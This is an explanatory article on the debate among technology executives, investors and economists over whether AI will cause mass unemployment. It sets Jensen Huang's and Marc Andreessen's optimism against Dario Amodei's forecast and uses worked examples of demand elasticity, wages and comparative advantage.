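# Technology executives and investors who reject forecasts of mass unemployment from AI

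## What do Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei disagree about?

Among people who build and finance artificial intelligence (AI), Dario Amodei is the best known of those who forecast that it will soon leave a large share of office workers without jobs. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jensen Huang is the best known of those who reject that forecast and expect AI to create more work than it removes. He led Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, until November 12, 2026, when the company announced his resignation.

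Speakers on both sides tend not to distinguish between whether jobs will change, whether particular workers will lose them, and whether total employment will fall. A task is one piece of work, such as reading an X-ray. A job is a set of tasks, so a machine can take over several of them without ending the job. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to a machine, whether or not the workers find other jobs. Mass unemployment is a large, lasting, economy-wide rise in the share of people who want work and cannot find it. An economy can have a lot of displacement without mass unemployment if people find new jobs about as fast as they lose old ones.

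Huang and Amodei agree on more than their exchanges suggest. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025), both expect AI to become smarter than humans soon and to reshape how people work. Huang also accepts that some people will lose their jobs, but he denies that there will be fewer jobs overall.

### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest. Even 10% would match the peak in US unemployment after the 2008 financial crisis.

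Amodei's forecast has two parts: the loss of half of entry-level office jobs, which is displacement, and unemployment of 10 to 20%, which would be mass unemployment if it lasted. The first would lead to the second only if the people who lost those jobs, and the graduates who would have taken them, did not find other work.

Most workers displaced by earlier machines, or their children, found other work. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei gave three reasons he thinks AI may be different. The first is speed, because people and institutions that could adapt to a change over decades may not manage it in a few years. The second is breadth. People displaced by a machine that does one kind of work move into neighboring kinds, but AI may be moving into those at the same time. The third is that developers fix AI's weaknesses quickly. This bears most directly on Huang's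 argument, because people often keep their jobs alongside a machine by shifting to whatever it does badly, and that helps them only briefly if the next model does those things well.

It is less clear whether Amodei still stands by his numbers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, wrote that Amodei had since walked the prediction back and now says automation may expand human responsibilities. The article does not quote Amodei saying this or give a replacement figure, so it is weak evidence of a retraction, though he may well have softened his tone. The May 2025 version is still the one with numbers and a deadline that can be checked.

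### Huang's answer in Paris

Huang's first well-known reply came on June 11, 2025, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Asked about the forecast, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he then accused Amodei of believing that AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. In Huang's telling, this last belief explains why Amodei thinks Anthropic should be the only company building AI.

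These are charges about who should control AI and about Amodei's motives. Employment comes into them only as a supposed pretext, and in an inflated form, since Amodei had spoken of half of entry-level office jobs and not of everyone's. If all three charges were true, they would still reveal nothing about the unemployment rate in 2030. (Critics can raise the matter of self-interest against Huang as well, whose company sold the chips.)

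Anthropic denied wanting a monopoly. A spokesperson told Nolan that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic can build safe and powerful AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, including Anthropic. The spokesperson added that Amodei stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs.

Huang argued that everybody's job will change, some jobs will become obsolete, and many new ones will appear, because "whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people." This is often true of individual companies, but not necessarily of a whole economy. A company that becomes more productive, meaning that it produces more per hour of work, may grow by taking customers from a rival, which then lays people off.

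### How his position hardened

A month later Huang gave a more careful version, probably his best. He told Axios that Amodei would be "absolutely correct" if people had no new ideas and today's work were all that humanity would ever need. In that world, higher productivity would mean fewer workers. *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he made the same point to CNN, saying that productivity gains turn into job losses if "the world runs out of ideas." He thinks it won't, and he cited the past 300, 100 and 60 years, over which productivity and employment rose together.

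So in July 2025 Huang named the condition under which he would be wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in Axios. He did not dispute the history, but said that companies making the technology have an obligation to be open about its possible effects so that people can prepare. The two sides were also talking about different lengths of time. Amodei's forecast covers only five years, and a pattern that holds over sixty years can include some very bad five-year stretches.

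By the spring of 2026 Huang had mostly dropped the condition from his public remarks. At a Stanford panel with the congressman Ro Khanna he called the story that AI destroys jobs "just false", according to Fast Company's *The Future of Work according to,Jensen Huang, the Nvidia Chief* (2026). He had also begun to argue that the warnings themselves do damage. Ma's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (2026) reports an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organization, in which Huang said it would be hurtful to talk graduates out of software engineering if the country then needed more engineers than ever. In that interview he did address Amodei's number in roughly its original form, calling the loss of 50% of entry-level jobs a "ridiculous" prediction by chief executives who think they know everything. In May he told a Milken Institute audience that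 his greatest concern was Americans becoming too afraid of AI to use it, according to the transcript, Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026).

The complaint about harm is a weaker answer to Amodei than it looks, because it holds only if the forecast is false. If junior programming jobs are about to disappear, a student who hears the warning and chooses something else is better off.

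Huang put his view most bluntly on June 6, 2026, when he told Bloomberg that talk of AI reducing jobs was "complete nonsense". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense* (Phillips, 2026) also reports his claim that the number of software engineers was going up. In July he used the phrase again, about the idea that AI would "destroy half of the American jobs" (Axios, 2026). In a public conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026) covered on September 2, he rejected the idea that all jobs would go. Amodei's forecast of May 2025 concerned half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is far fewer than half of all jobs. Huang's case is easier to make against the larger claims than against that forecast.

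Meanwhile, Huang was talking more about manual work. In late August, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates warned that AI could lead to massive unemployment. Huang replied on Fox Business that chip plants, computer plants and data centers were already creating hundreds of thousands of jobs. Fore (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'* that Huang expected a boom in the skilled trades and also thought white-collar jobs were safe for now.

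On September 23 Huang appeared on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. Their exchange, as Scribner (2026) describes it in *Enough predictions*, was mainly about catastrophe. Klein asked about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, that there is a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing societal collapse. (This estimate is unrelated to Amodei's similar figure for unemployment.) Huang said that the number had no basis in research, that such talk could scare young people away from college, and that the forecasters' record was "horrible". Hinton himself had called estimates of this kind a "wild guess". Huang called for "enough predictions", though he had made one himself when he told Axios in 2025 that "there will be more jobs", without giving a number or a date.

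### The argument step by step

Huang explained his reasoning most fully in a July 2026 talk at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator (reported that month by Quiroz-Gutierrez). He argued that AI automates tasks, but that a job remains because its tasks only serve its purpose. Once tasks are cheap, in his view, a company can take on projects it used to leave undone, and it hires more people to do them.

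Both sides agree that AI will take over tasks, and the effect on a given job depends on how much of it is left afterwards. Huang likes to cite radiology, a profession that has grown since Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Radiologists still have a good deal to do when software reads the scans, because they also consult with other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. A job that consists almost entirely of one routine task doesn't leave such other work, and employers often give routine tasks to beginners. Amodei's point about quick repairs also applies, since the remaining tasks protect a worker only for as long as AI does them badly.

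Huang told the Special Competitive Studies Project that in software engineering, the task is coding, while the purpose is to innovate, solve problems, connect ideas and notice new needs. This is a fair description of what good engineers do, but a job's purpose can survive while fewer people serve it. Huang's own example of truck drivers shows how. He suggested to Axios in 2025 that trucks would drive themselves between cities and that long-haul drivers, many of whom don't love their jobs, could become short-haul drivers who sleep at home. The purpose would still be to move freight, and the new job may well be nicer, but each load would take far fewer hours of human driving. The number of drivers would hold up only if freight grew enough to make up the difference, and Huang did not say whether it would.

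He gives a better reason for thinking that companies will still need people. In the conversation with Lutnick, he predicted artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental work) within a few years, but denied that a company could then connect to an AI service and leave everything to it. He argued that someone has to supply the purpose, the context and the relevant information. That seems right for current companies, but it gives little indication of how many people this will take.

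The heart of the argument is the next step, about unmet demand. Huang says that pessimists treat the demand for code as fixed, at a billion lines a day for instance, when the world needs a trillion. (Economists call the general form of this mistake the lump-of-labor fallacy, and the investor Marc Andreessen has made more of it than Huang has.) The arithmetic is simple. The number of workers a company needs equals its total output divided by the output of each worker:

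workers needed = total output ÷ output per worker

If AI makes each engineer ten times as productive, a company has to want ten times as much software to keep all its engineers. If it wants twenty times as much, it doubles its staff. If it wants only five times as much, it lets half of them go, even though it produces far more than before. By Huang's figures, demand could grow a thousandfold, so companies would need more engineers unless productivity rose at least as much. But his trillion lines of code is a picture of what people could use, not an estimate of what customers would pay for, and a backlog of ideas supports jobs only if someone will pay for the work.

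Even then, the company might not hire. Ma connects Huang's claim with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently may increase its total use. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies it to AI. He argues that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, and that cheaper legal and consulting services will likewise mean more firms and more workers in those fields. The comparison works only if demand for human labor rises as demand for coal did, and it may not. If AI can do most of the additional work, demand will rise for AI and the chips that run it instead. So "running out of ideas" isn't quite the right test, because companies with plenty of ideas could still hire few people if machines did most of the work of carrying them out.

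Huang estimated in the interview that Ma reported that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years, because companies that adopt it grow faster. But companies that are already growing may also be the ones with money to spend on AI, so some of this pattern would appear even if AI had caused none of the growth.

### Construction jobs and junior workers

Huang often argues at the same time that building chip plants and data centers creates jobs, but this is a separate argument. Those jobs depend on how much companies invest in AI infrastructure, and they would exist even if every claim about tasks and purposes were wrong. They may also be short-lived. In the Milken conversation, Huang spoke of hundreds of thousands of jobs "for the next four or five years", about as long as the period Amodei's forecast covers. Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026) adds that many of these jobs are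 temporary and that a finished data center keeps far fewer workers. A building boom could therefore hold unemployment down until 2030 and make Amodei's forecast fail, without showing that AI creates lasting work for the people it displaces.

Huang concedes that AI will displace some workers. He told Axios in 2025 that "some people will lose jobs". In January 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, he admitted that some jobs would disappear altogether, and he has also said that workers who use AI well may outcompete those who don't. He repeated in August that "some jobs will be eliminated". None of these statements includes a figure or a list of occupations.

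They also don't single out junior workers, the group Amodei's forecast is about. When Huang mentions young people, he usually says that gloomy talk will put them off college or programming. Axios checked his claims in July 2026 and found that AI was not replacing workers en masse, but that AI, or the expectation of what it will do, could be helping to hold back the hiring of young workers. The skilled trades are at best a partial answer, since a graduate who cannot find a first job as an analyst would need years of training to become an electrician. If companies kept cutting junior office jobs while hiring builders and experienced engineers, total employment could rise as Huang expects, and the first half of Amodei's forecast could still come true.

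## Why does Marc Andreessen say technology cannot cause mass unemployment?

Unlike Huang, who reasons mostly about individual companies, Marc Andreessen makes an argument about the whole economy. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks new technology has always led to more jobs at higher wages and always will.

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, counts Andreessen among the market optimists, who expect markets to create enough new jobs without policy changes. This fits the view Andreessen gave on his firm's podcast, in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), that the free market should decide the future of AI. Conditional optimists, such as the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, also think AI could create more jobs than it removes, but they say this depends on which uses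 of AI a society encourages and whether workers get help learning new skills.

Andreessen wrote two essays about jobs in 2023, three months apart, and gave quite different reasons in them for the same conclusion.

### From lower prices to new jobs

In June, Andreessen (2023) published a fuller essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which addressed five supposed dangers of AI. The third was the loss of all jobs. He traced this fear to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work done by machines leaves less for people.

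In his account, a new technology raises productivity, which lowers the prices of the goods it helps to make. Customers spend the money they save on other things. This extra demand, which economists call the income effect, gives entrepreneurs a reason to create new products and industries, which employ the people whom machines replaced.

So the argument assumes that technology displaces some workers. Andreessen concludes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which is plainly wrong about particular jobs. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, remarked that few loom-tenders remain and suggested that Andreessen must mean that technology doesn't destroy jobs without making others possible. Under that reading, the statement is a serious claim about mass unemployment.

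Andreessen also argues that technology raises wages. In his account, employers pay people according to their marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds. A worker with better technology adds more, so the employer raises their pay, or a competitor hires them away. As long as markets function normally and companies can adopt technology freely, he expects jobs and wages to keep rising forever, because human wants have no limit.

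This step is weaker than the first, because marginal productivity differs from output per worker. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker roughly quadruples. But a second overseer would add almost no output, and the shop has little reason to pay the first one four times as much.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which AI's effect on wages depends on how easily employers can substitute it for labor, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is below 1, more AI raises both wages and labor's share of national income. Between 1 and about 3, wages still rise but labor's share falls, and above about 3 wages fall too. Andreessen's claim about wages therefore holds in this model unless AI is a close substitute for workers.

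Andreessen considered the extreme case, in which AI can replace all human labor. He wrote that productivity would then grow faster than ever and prices would drop to almost nothing. People could afford far more, demand would surge, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could" to meet it. If AI took over that work too, the cycle would repeat.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that entrepreneurs would employ both "people and AI". AI that can do all existing work may be able to do the new work from the start, and Andreessen gives no reason why entrepreneurs would choose people for it. It is also unclear where people without wages would get money to spend. Andreessen argues in his next section that the owners of AI will sell it cheaply to everyone, because they profit most from the largest market. That is a good reason to expect cheap products, but customers still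 need some income to buy them.

### The argument from regulation

In March, Andreessen had made a different argument in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, which he wrote under his online name, pmarca. He left the standard economic arguments for later and said they weren't even needed, because AI is "already illegal for most of the economy".

He based this on a chart of inflation-adjusted prices in a dozen sectors. Prices had fallen where companies could innovate freely, and risen in education, health care and housing, where he blamed regulation, licensing and monopolies for keeping technology out. As one group of sectors gets cheaper and the other more expensive, the expensive group makes up more and more of the economy, and he thought it was heading for 99%. AI therefore cannot raise overall unemployment, he concluded, "even if the Luddite arguments are right this time". (The Luddites were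 English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.)

The two essays are consistent if they cover different parts of the economy, because AI takes no jobs where rules keep it out and creates new demand where it gets in. Andreessen hadn't changed his mind about the rules by June, when he wrote that housing, education and health care were the sectors most resistant to new technology. But the essays can't both describe most of the economy. If most of it is closed to AI, most prices will never fall in the way required for the boom predicted in June, and if most of it is open, the rules don't provide the protection described in March. Andreessen also thinks the barriers do harm, so in March he was relying on a safeguard that he would rather see removed.

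A mixture of lightly and heavily regulated sectors could be worse for workers than either alone. AI might spread through software and customer service, where few rules stop it, and people might spend the resulting savings on medical care and housing. If licensing and building limits prevent those sectors from expanding, the extra money would raise prices and pay for few new workers. A laid-off programmer might also need years of training to get a license.

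The March essay overstates its case even for the regulated sectors. They may account for a large share of the economy's spending without accounting for a large share of its jobs. And licensing rules, as Tawil describes them, restrict which tasks AI may legally perform in medicine, law and finance, but don't ban it from those fields.

### What David George adds and concedes

Andreessen has since repeated the June argument more bluntly. In March 2026 he said that "this entire labor displacement thing is 100% incorrect", according to Fortune (2026), and that AI was simply giving coders more work. In May, David George, a general partner at his firm, published what Fortune (2026) called the most expansive version yet of the firm's case.

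George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, agrees with the pessimists that the price of cognition, or thinking work, is collapsing. But he argues that when an important input becomes cheap, people find new uses for it. Fossil fuels, for example, put whalers and woodcutters out of business but also made plastics possible. He expects cheap cognition to open up work in robotics, space and biotechnology, which would increase demand for cognition. He thinks anyone who predicts mass unemployment must believe that people already have about as much cognition as they will ever want.

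Even if most of the gains go to a few owners, Andreessen writes, those owners will have to spend their money somewhere, and this will create new service industries. The income effect would then come through profits instead of lower prices.

George concedes more than Andreessen does. He writes that some jobs will disappear, others will shrink, and there will be "painful transitions", for which he supports retraining. In a footnote he admits that demand for some things has a limit, though he insists that cognition is different. A person can own only so many smartphones, and a third car is probably too many for a household, so making them more efficiently lowers costs without raising output much.

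It may well be, but his conclusion depends on demand for human cognition, and here, as with Huang's backlog of ideas, machines could do most of the extra work. George also rejects a more extreme claim than Amodei's forecast, namely that unemployment will be economy-wide and permanent. Ten years of unemployment above 10% would be a disaster by most people's standards, but it would be compatible with his essay if the jobs came back afterwards.

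### Where the money goes

A small calculation shows what the income effect can and can't do. Suppose people buy 1,000 units of a service, each unit takes one hour of labor at $100 an hour, and the price equals the labor cost. Customers then spend $100,000 on 1,000 hours of work. If AI that costs nothing to use halves the labor in each unit, the price falls to $50.

How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price multiplies the quantity by the square root of 2:

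units bought = 1,000 × √2 ≈ 1,414

hours of work = 1,414 × 0.5 ≈ 707

Customers now spend about $70,700, which leaves them with $29,300 for other things. If all of that pays for human work at $100 an hour, it buys 293 hours, and total work is still 1,000 hours. The total also stays the same at other elasticities, as long as every dollar that customers move into or out of other purchases pays for human work:

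| Elasticity of demand | Hours in the service | Change in hours elsewhere | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 707 | +293 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,414 | −414 | 1,000 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the service itself hires more people, which is the case Huang and George like to describe. But customers then spend $41,400 more on it and have to spend that much less on other things.

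Now suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and people spend half of the freed $29,300 on goods that machines make without human help. The other half buys only 146 hours of work, so total work falls to about 854 hours. Elasticity therefore determines which industries people work in, while the total amount of work depends on how much of the spending pays for human labor. Economists' debates about whether demand for legal advice or software is elastic are mainly relevant to jobs for lawyers and programmers, and much less to total employment.

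AI isn't free, however. If an AI company charged $25 per unit, the service would cost $75 per unit, and customers would buy about 1,155 units. The service would need 577 hours of labor, and customers' savings would pay for another 134 elsewhere. The AI company would receive about $28,900. Spending all of that on human work would add the missing 289 hours and bring the total back to 1,000. If the company instead bought chips and electricity from highly automated suppliers, most of those hours would not be replaced.

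Tawil identifies how the gains will be spent as a key point of dispute. Pessimists expect companies to put them into data centers and further automation, while optimists expect people to spend much of them on construction, hospitality, therapy and other work that people do for one another. Andreessen doesn't distinguish between these kinds of spending in his essay, because he treats new demand and new jobs as nearly the same thing.

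### Who does the new work, and for what pay?

Andreessen and George are right that the amount of work isn't fixed, but that doesn't rule out mass unemployment. New work may go to machines, come years after the old jobs have gone, or pay too little to live on.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that automation displaces workers, while new tasks bring workers back into production and so always raise the demand for labor. They call this second effect reinstatement, and Andreessen's new industries are an example of it. But nothing in their account ensures that new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. They found that employment had grown more slowly over the three decades before their paper because displacement had sped up, reinstatement had weakened and productivity had grown more slowly. Employment still grew, so this is not evidence of mass unemployment,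 but it is evidence against the idea that replacement jobs come automatically.

The economist Anton Korinek, whom Tawil quotes, thinks that fully general AI could make labor "optional for the economy". Pascual Restrepo, the second author of the 2019 paper and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, describes what such an economy might look like in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. AI then eventually does all the work that economic growth requires, such as producing energy and advancing science, though people may do some of it too. Other work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may remain entirely human.

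People can still earn wages in this model, because using a person saves computing power that could do something else. But no employer will pay more than the saving is worth:

highest possible wage = computing power needed to do the person's work × value of output per unit of computing power

Wages therefore stop rising with the economy. As computing power grows, total output grows with it, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

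Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more there. The proof assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce resources. Otherwise, people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for things like land. The result also applies only to total wages, so some people could still lose a great deal.

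The model supports Andreessen's conclusion that people will have work but contradicts his claim that their wages will rise forever. It assumes that wages adjust until everyone has a job, so it can't settle whether technology could cause mass unemployment.

The limit it describes may also be far away. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, and a human brain between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. By those figures, the computers match at most 100,000 brains. But AI may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job, which would bring the limit closer.

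Until then, much depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo finds that companies automate gradually and workers have time to move. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, they automate a task as soon as an algorithm can do it, and the wages of the people who did it can drop suddenly. Amodei's warning about speed makes sense mainly in the second case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he too expects jobs to change radically and workers to have to adapt a lot.

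### The optimists' best replies

One reply to the idea of full automation is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing even when someone else is better at everything. Suppose an hour on an AI server could produce either $500 worth of drug research or ten hours of bookkeeping. Using it for bookkeeping means giving up $500 of research, or $50 for each hour of bookkeeping, so a company will prefer a human bookkeeper who asks for less than $50 an hour.

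This is a good argument that people will have something to do, but not that they will earn any particular wage. If servers become so plentiful that another hour of research is worth only $50, the bookkeeper can't ask for more than $5. Comparative advantage also doesn't mean that any essential work will be left to people. Restrepo points out that if AI did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half, the human half would soon hold back the whole economy, and it would be profitable to use AI there too.

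Optimists can also say that customers will want a person for some things. Restrepo doubts that this will protect much work that matters. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and probably few would. But he accepts that live performance and hospitality might stay human, and his wage limit looks doubtful for some of this work. The limit holds only if enough computing power could make up for the absence of a person, which it can't when customers are paying for a person.

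Even a small amount of work reserved for people could keep wages rising. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if machines can never do one essential physical task. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as moving around a room, are often hard for machines.) In its main case, labor keeps a constant share of income however much computing power grows. If that share were 20%, wages would rise in step with the economy, even though machines did all the mental work. The same mathematics would apply to human company if people always spent a fixed share of their income on it. The share is constant because of the particular equation the paper uses, and with other equations it could change as the economy grows. Still, this is the best support for Andreessen's optimism about wages, though it depends on a limit to what machines can do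 that Andreessen doesn't claim in his essay.

Andreessen and George themselves rely most on the reply that human wants are unlimited. In the worked example, unlimited wants make it likely that customers will spend the $29,300, but not that they will spend it on anyone's labor. The reply is stronger for services that still need many people. Tawil quotes Autor as saying that demand for health care, education and computer code "appears almost limitless", but doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much. Autor thinks AI could help restore middle-skill jobs in the United States if people use it well. He calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

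## Which other technology leaders reject the forecasts, and which share them?

Autor and Andreessen both think AI could create more jobs than it removes, but they expect quite different things from the technology. In the April 2026 Carnegie paper, Tawil sorts the people in this debate into three camps: the alarmed, the patient and the excited. The camps differ over how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strong job creation will be.

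| Camp | When AI will do many work tasks reliably | How strongly new jobs will appear | Some of the people in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weakly | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek, Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Patient | After more than 10 years | Moderately | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
| Excited | No shared view | Strongly | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |

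Someone can reject a forecast of mass unemployment because they expect AI to spread slowly, or because they expect it to create plenty of work however fast it spreads.

The excited include both market optimists and conditional optimists. Market optimists who expect AI to soon become very capable base their optimism on rising incomes and new businesses. Conditional optimists more often expect employers to rebuild existing jobs around tasks AI does badly. A portfolio manager, for example, might leave the first draft of a financial model to AI and spend more time with clients. But companies can also respond to higher productivity by employing fewer people, and Tawil thinks a lot depends on which they choose.

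Tawil adds that each camp could be right at a different time. Companies might adopt AI slowly for years, until a breakthrough removes the obstacles and the changes come all at once.

### Why the optimists expect enough work

Tawil counts Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, as a market optimist who argues from history, like Andreessen. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's co-founder, made the narrower point on a podcast in early 2026 that AI had been advancing since at least 2012 without destroying jobs on a catastrophic scale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*). That is a fair reply to anyone who expected a collapse by now. But for most of those years AI couldn't write a usable report or computer program, so the record is weak evidence of what will happen once it can do most of an office job.

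Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, thinks AI makes it cheaper to write code and deal with customers, so companies expand and need more staff overall, according to 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese report from July. This is the same argument Slok makes about the Jevons paradox, and it has the same weakness, which is that AI might do the extra work.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, went further in June 2026, saying that AI might lead to a shortage of workers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, was more guarded. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), citing a July *Wall Street Journal* report, reports him as saying that there should in theory be more jobs if companies raise people's productivity faster than they automate their work. His qualified optimism depends on how companies behave rather than on what governments do.

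Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, and Naveen Rao, who runs the start-up Unconventional AI, see new work in building and managing AI. Gelsinger and Rao (2026), in *we've seen Silicon Valley move fast and break things*, which appeared on September 19, describe technicians at Intel's chip plants who used to check pipes for leaks of deadly gases. Intel gave this task to robot dogs and put technicians in charge of the dogs, a safer and probably more interesting job. But only some of the technicians made the move, and one person can presumably look after several dogs. Rao's company designed a chip in six months without a dedicated team, and he says it can't hire people fast enough. But an AI start-up would probably be short of staff during an investment boom even if AI were cutting jobs elsewhere.

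Gelsinger and Rao's better argument is that many industries already have too few workers. More than 11,000 Americans turn 65 every day, and by their figures AI infrastructure construction is short about 350,000 workers this year. Automation may displace nobody in industries with shortages, and people who lose jobs elsewhere have vacancies to fill. This is more reassuring about total employment than about office workers, since the growing fields they mention are mostly construction and health care. They also accept that AI is bringing about in a few years the kind of transition that used to take much longer, which is one of Amodei's main reasons for worry.

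Companies also need people to connect AI to their data, test it and check its output. Tawil compares this with the computer boom, which created a large services industry around firms such as Accenture and Infosys. But some of this work exists only because AI makes mistakes, and that part will shrink as AI improves. Bill Gates expects the biggest shift for workers to come when AI does nearly error-free work, according to Mediaite's *‘This is Insane!’ Bill Gates Shouts a Five-Alarm Warning*.

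The patient camp doubts that this will happen soon. Tawil puts Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, among the researchers who think that AI needs fundamentally new ideas to overcome its main weaknesses, and that nobody can count on finding them. That view is about the technology, and Tawil doesn't quote LeCun on employment. Others in this camp argue that if AI is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone may have to check everything. They also expect companies to adopt AI slowly, just as factories took more than forty years to adopt electricity.

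The evidence about AI's limits is quickly becoming outdated. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects that would take a person several days. In March 2026, the best system completed 4.17% of the projects at least as well as a professional. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The argument that adoption will be slow holds up better, because a company that buys a much more capable model still has the same scattered data, legal liabilities and habits.

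### Where these arguments conflict

The boom Andreessen predicts depends on AI making many things much cheaper. If AI is too unreliable to replace many lawyers, it is probably also too unreliable to make legal services very cheap, in which case the extra demand that he expects will create jobs won't arrive. An optimist therefore can't simply add the patient camp's reasons to Andreessen's.

AI may turn out to be what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a "so-so" technology, good enough to replace people but not to make the economy much richer. Suppose an hour of clerical work costs $30 and AI can do it for $28. The employer no longer needs the clerk but saves only $2, so customers or shareholders have only $2 more to spend elsewhere. The other $28 goes to AI companies and their suppliers, who may spend little of it on labor. The argument that weak AI will leave people in their jobs and strong AI will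 create new ones doesn't cover this case.

Conditional optimists have a more consistent position. They can expect AI to do many tasks well and some badly, so that workers produce more and companies still need them. This position no longer holds if developers quickly improve AI at the tasks it does badly, as Amodei expects.

### Gates, Altman and Suleyman change their minds

In August 2025 Gates was worried mainly about how fast AI was advancing. Coacci (2025), in *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’*, reports that Gates asked on CNN whether AI was coming too fast for people to adjust. But Gates also said that higher productivity could mean smaller school classes or longer vacations, "so it's not a bad thing."

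A year later Gates sounded much more like Amodei. In an essay on August 26, 2026, he predicted "far fewer" jobs unless governments intervene, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). He argued that earlier technologies spread over generations and created new work that needed human thinking, but AI can now substitute for that thinking. He also thinks AI will affect so many industries at once that people who lose their jobs in one will find few openings in others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a *New York Times* interview, describes his shock at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he considers in a meaningful sense better at coding than he is.

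Gates wants to tax AI use, both to make replacing people more expensive and to fund help for people who lose work. He would also reserve some jobs for humans, such as caregiving. He is closer to Autor than the labels "alarmed" and "excited" suggest, because both think the outcome depends on policy. Gates expects a bad outcome if governments do nothing, while Autor thinks the right policies could make a good one possible.

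Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became less pessimistic about jobs. In 2025 he said that "a lot of jobs will go away", according to Moneywise's *Sam Altman says he was initially wrong about AI*. On May 26, 2026, he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he was "delighted to be wrong", because AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected by then. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports his explanation, which was that he had let AI answer his messages, realized how much people care about dealing with a person, and gone back to answering some himself. He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", though he didn't rule out the risk entirely.

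The losses hadn't come by May 2026, which is good evidence against Altman's earlier timing but not much evidence about 2030. His explanation fits a chief executive's messages better than it fits bookkeeping, where few customers care who did the work. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), published in April, covers 921 occupations and gives more reasons a job may survive even if AI can do many of its tasks. Someone may have to be accountable, the work may be physical, or lower prices may increase demand.

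Altman has kept to his new position. In July he predicted that people would be "much busier" than they expected even after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*. In August he criticized the AI industry for dwelling on job losses and extinction, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). By late October he was encouraging young people entering the workforce to "go do the new thing" (Moore (2026), in *I think this is a great time*).

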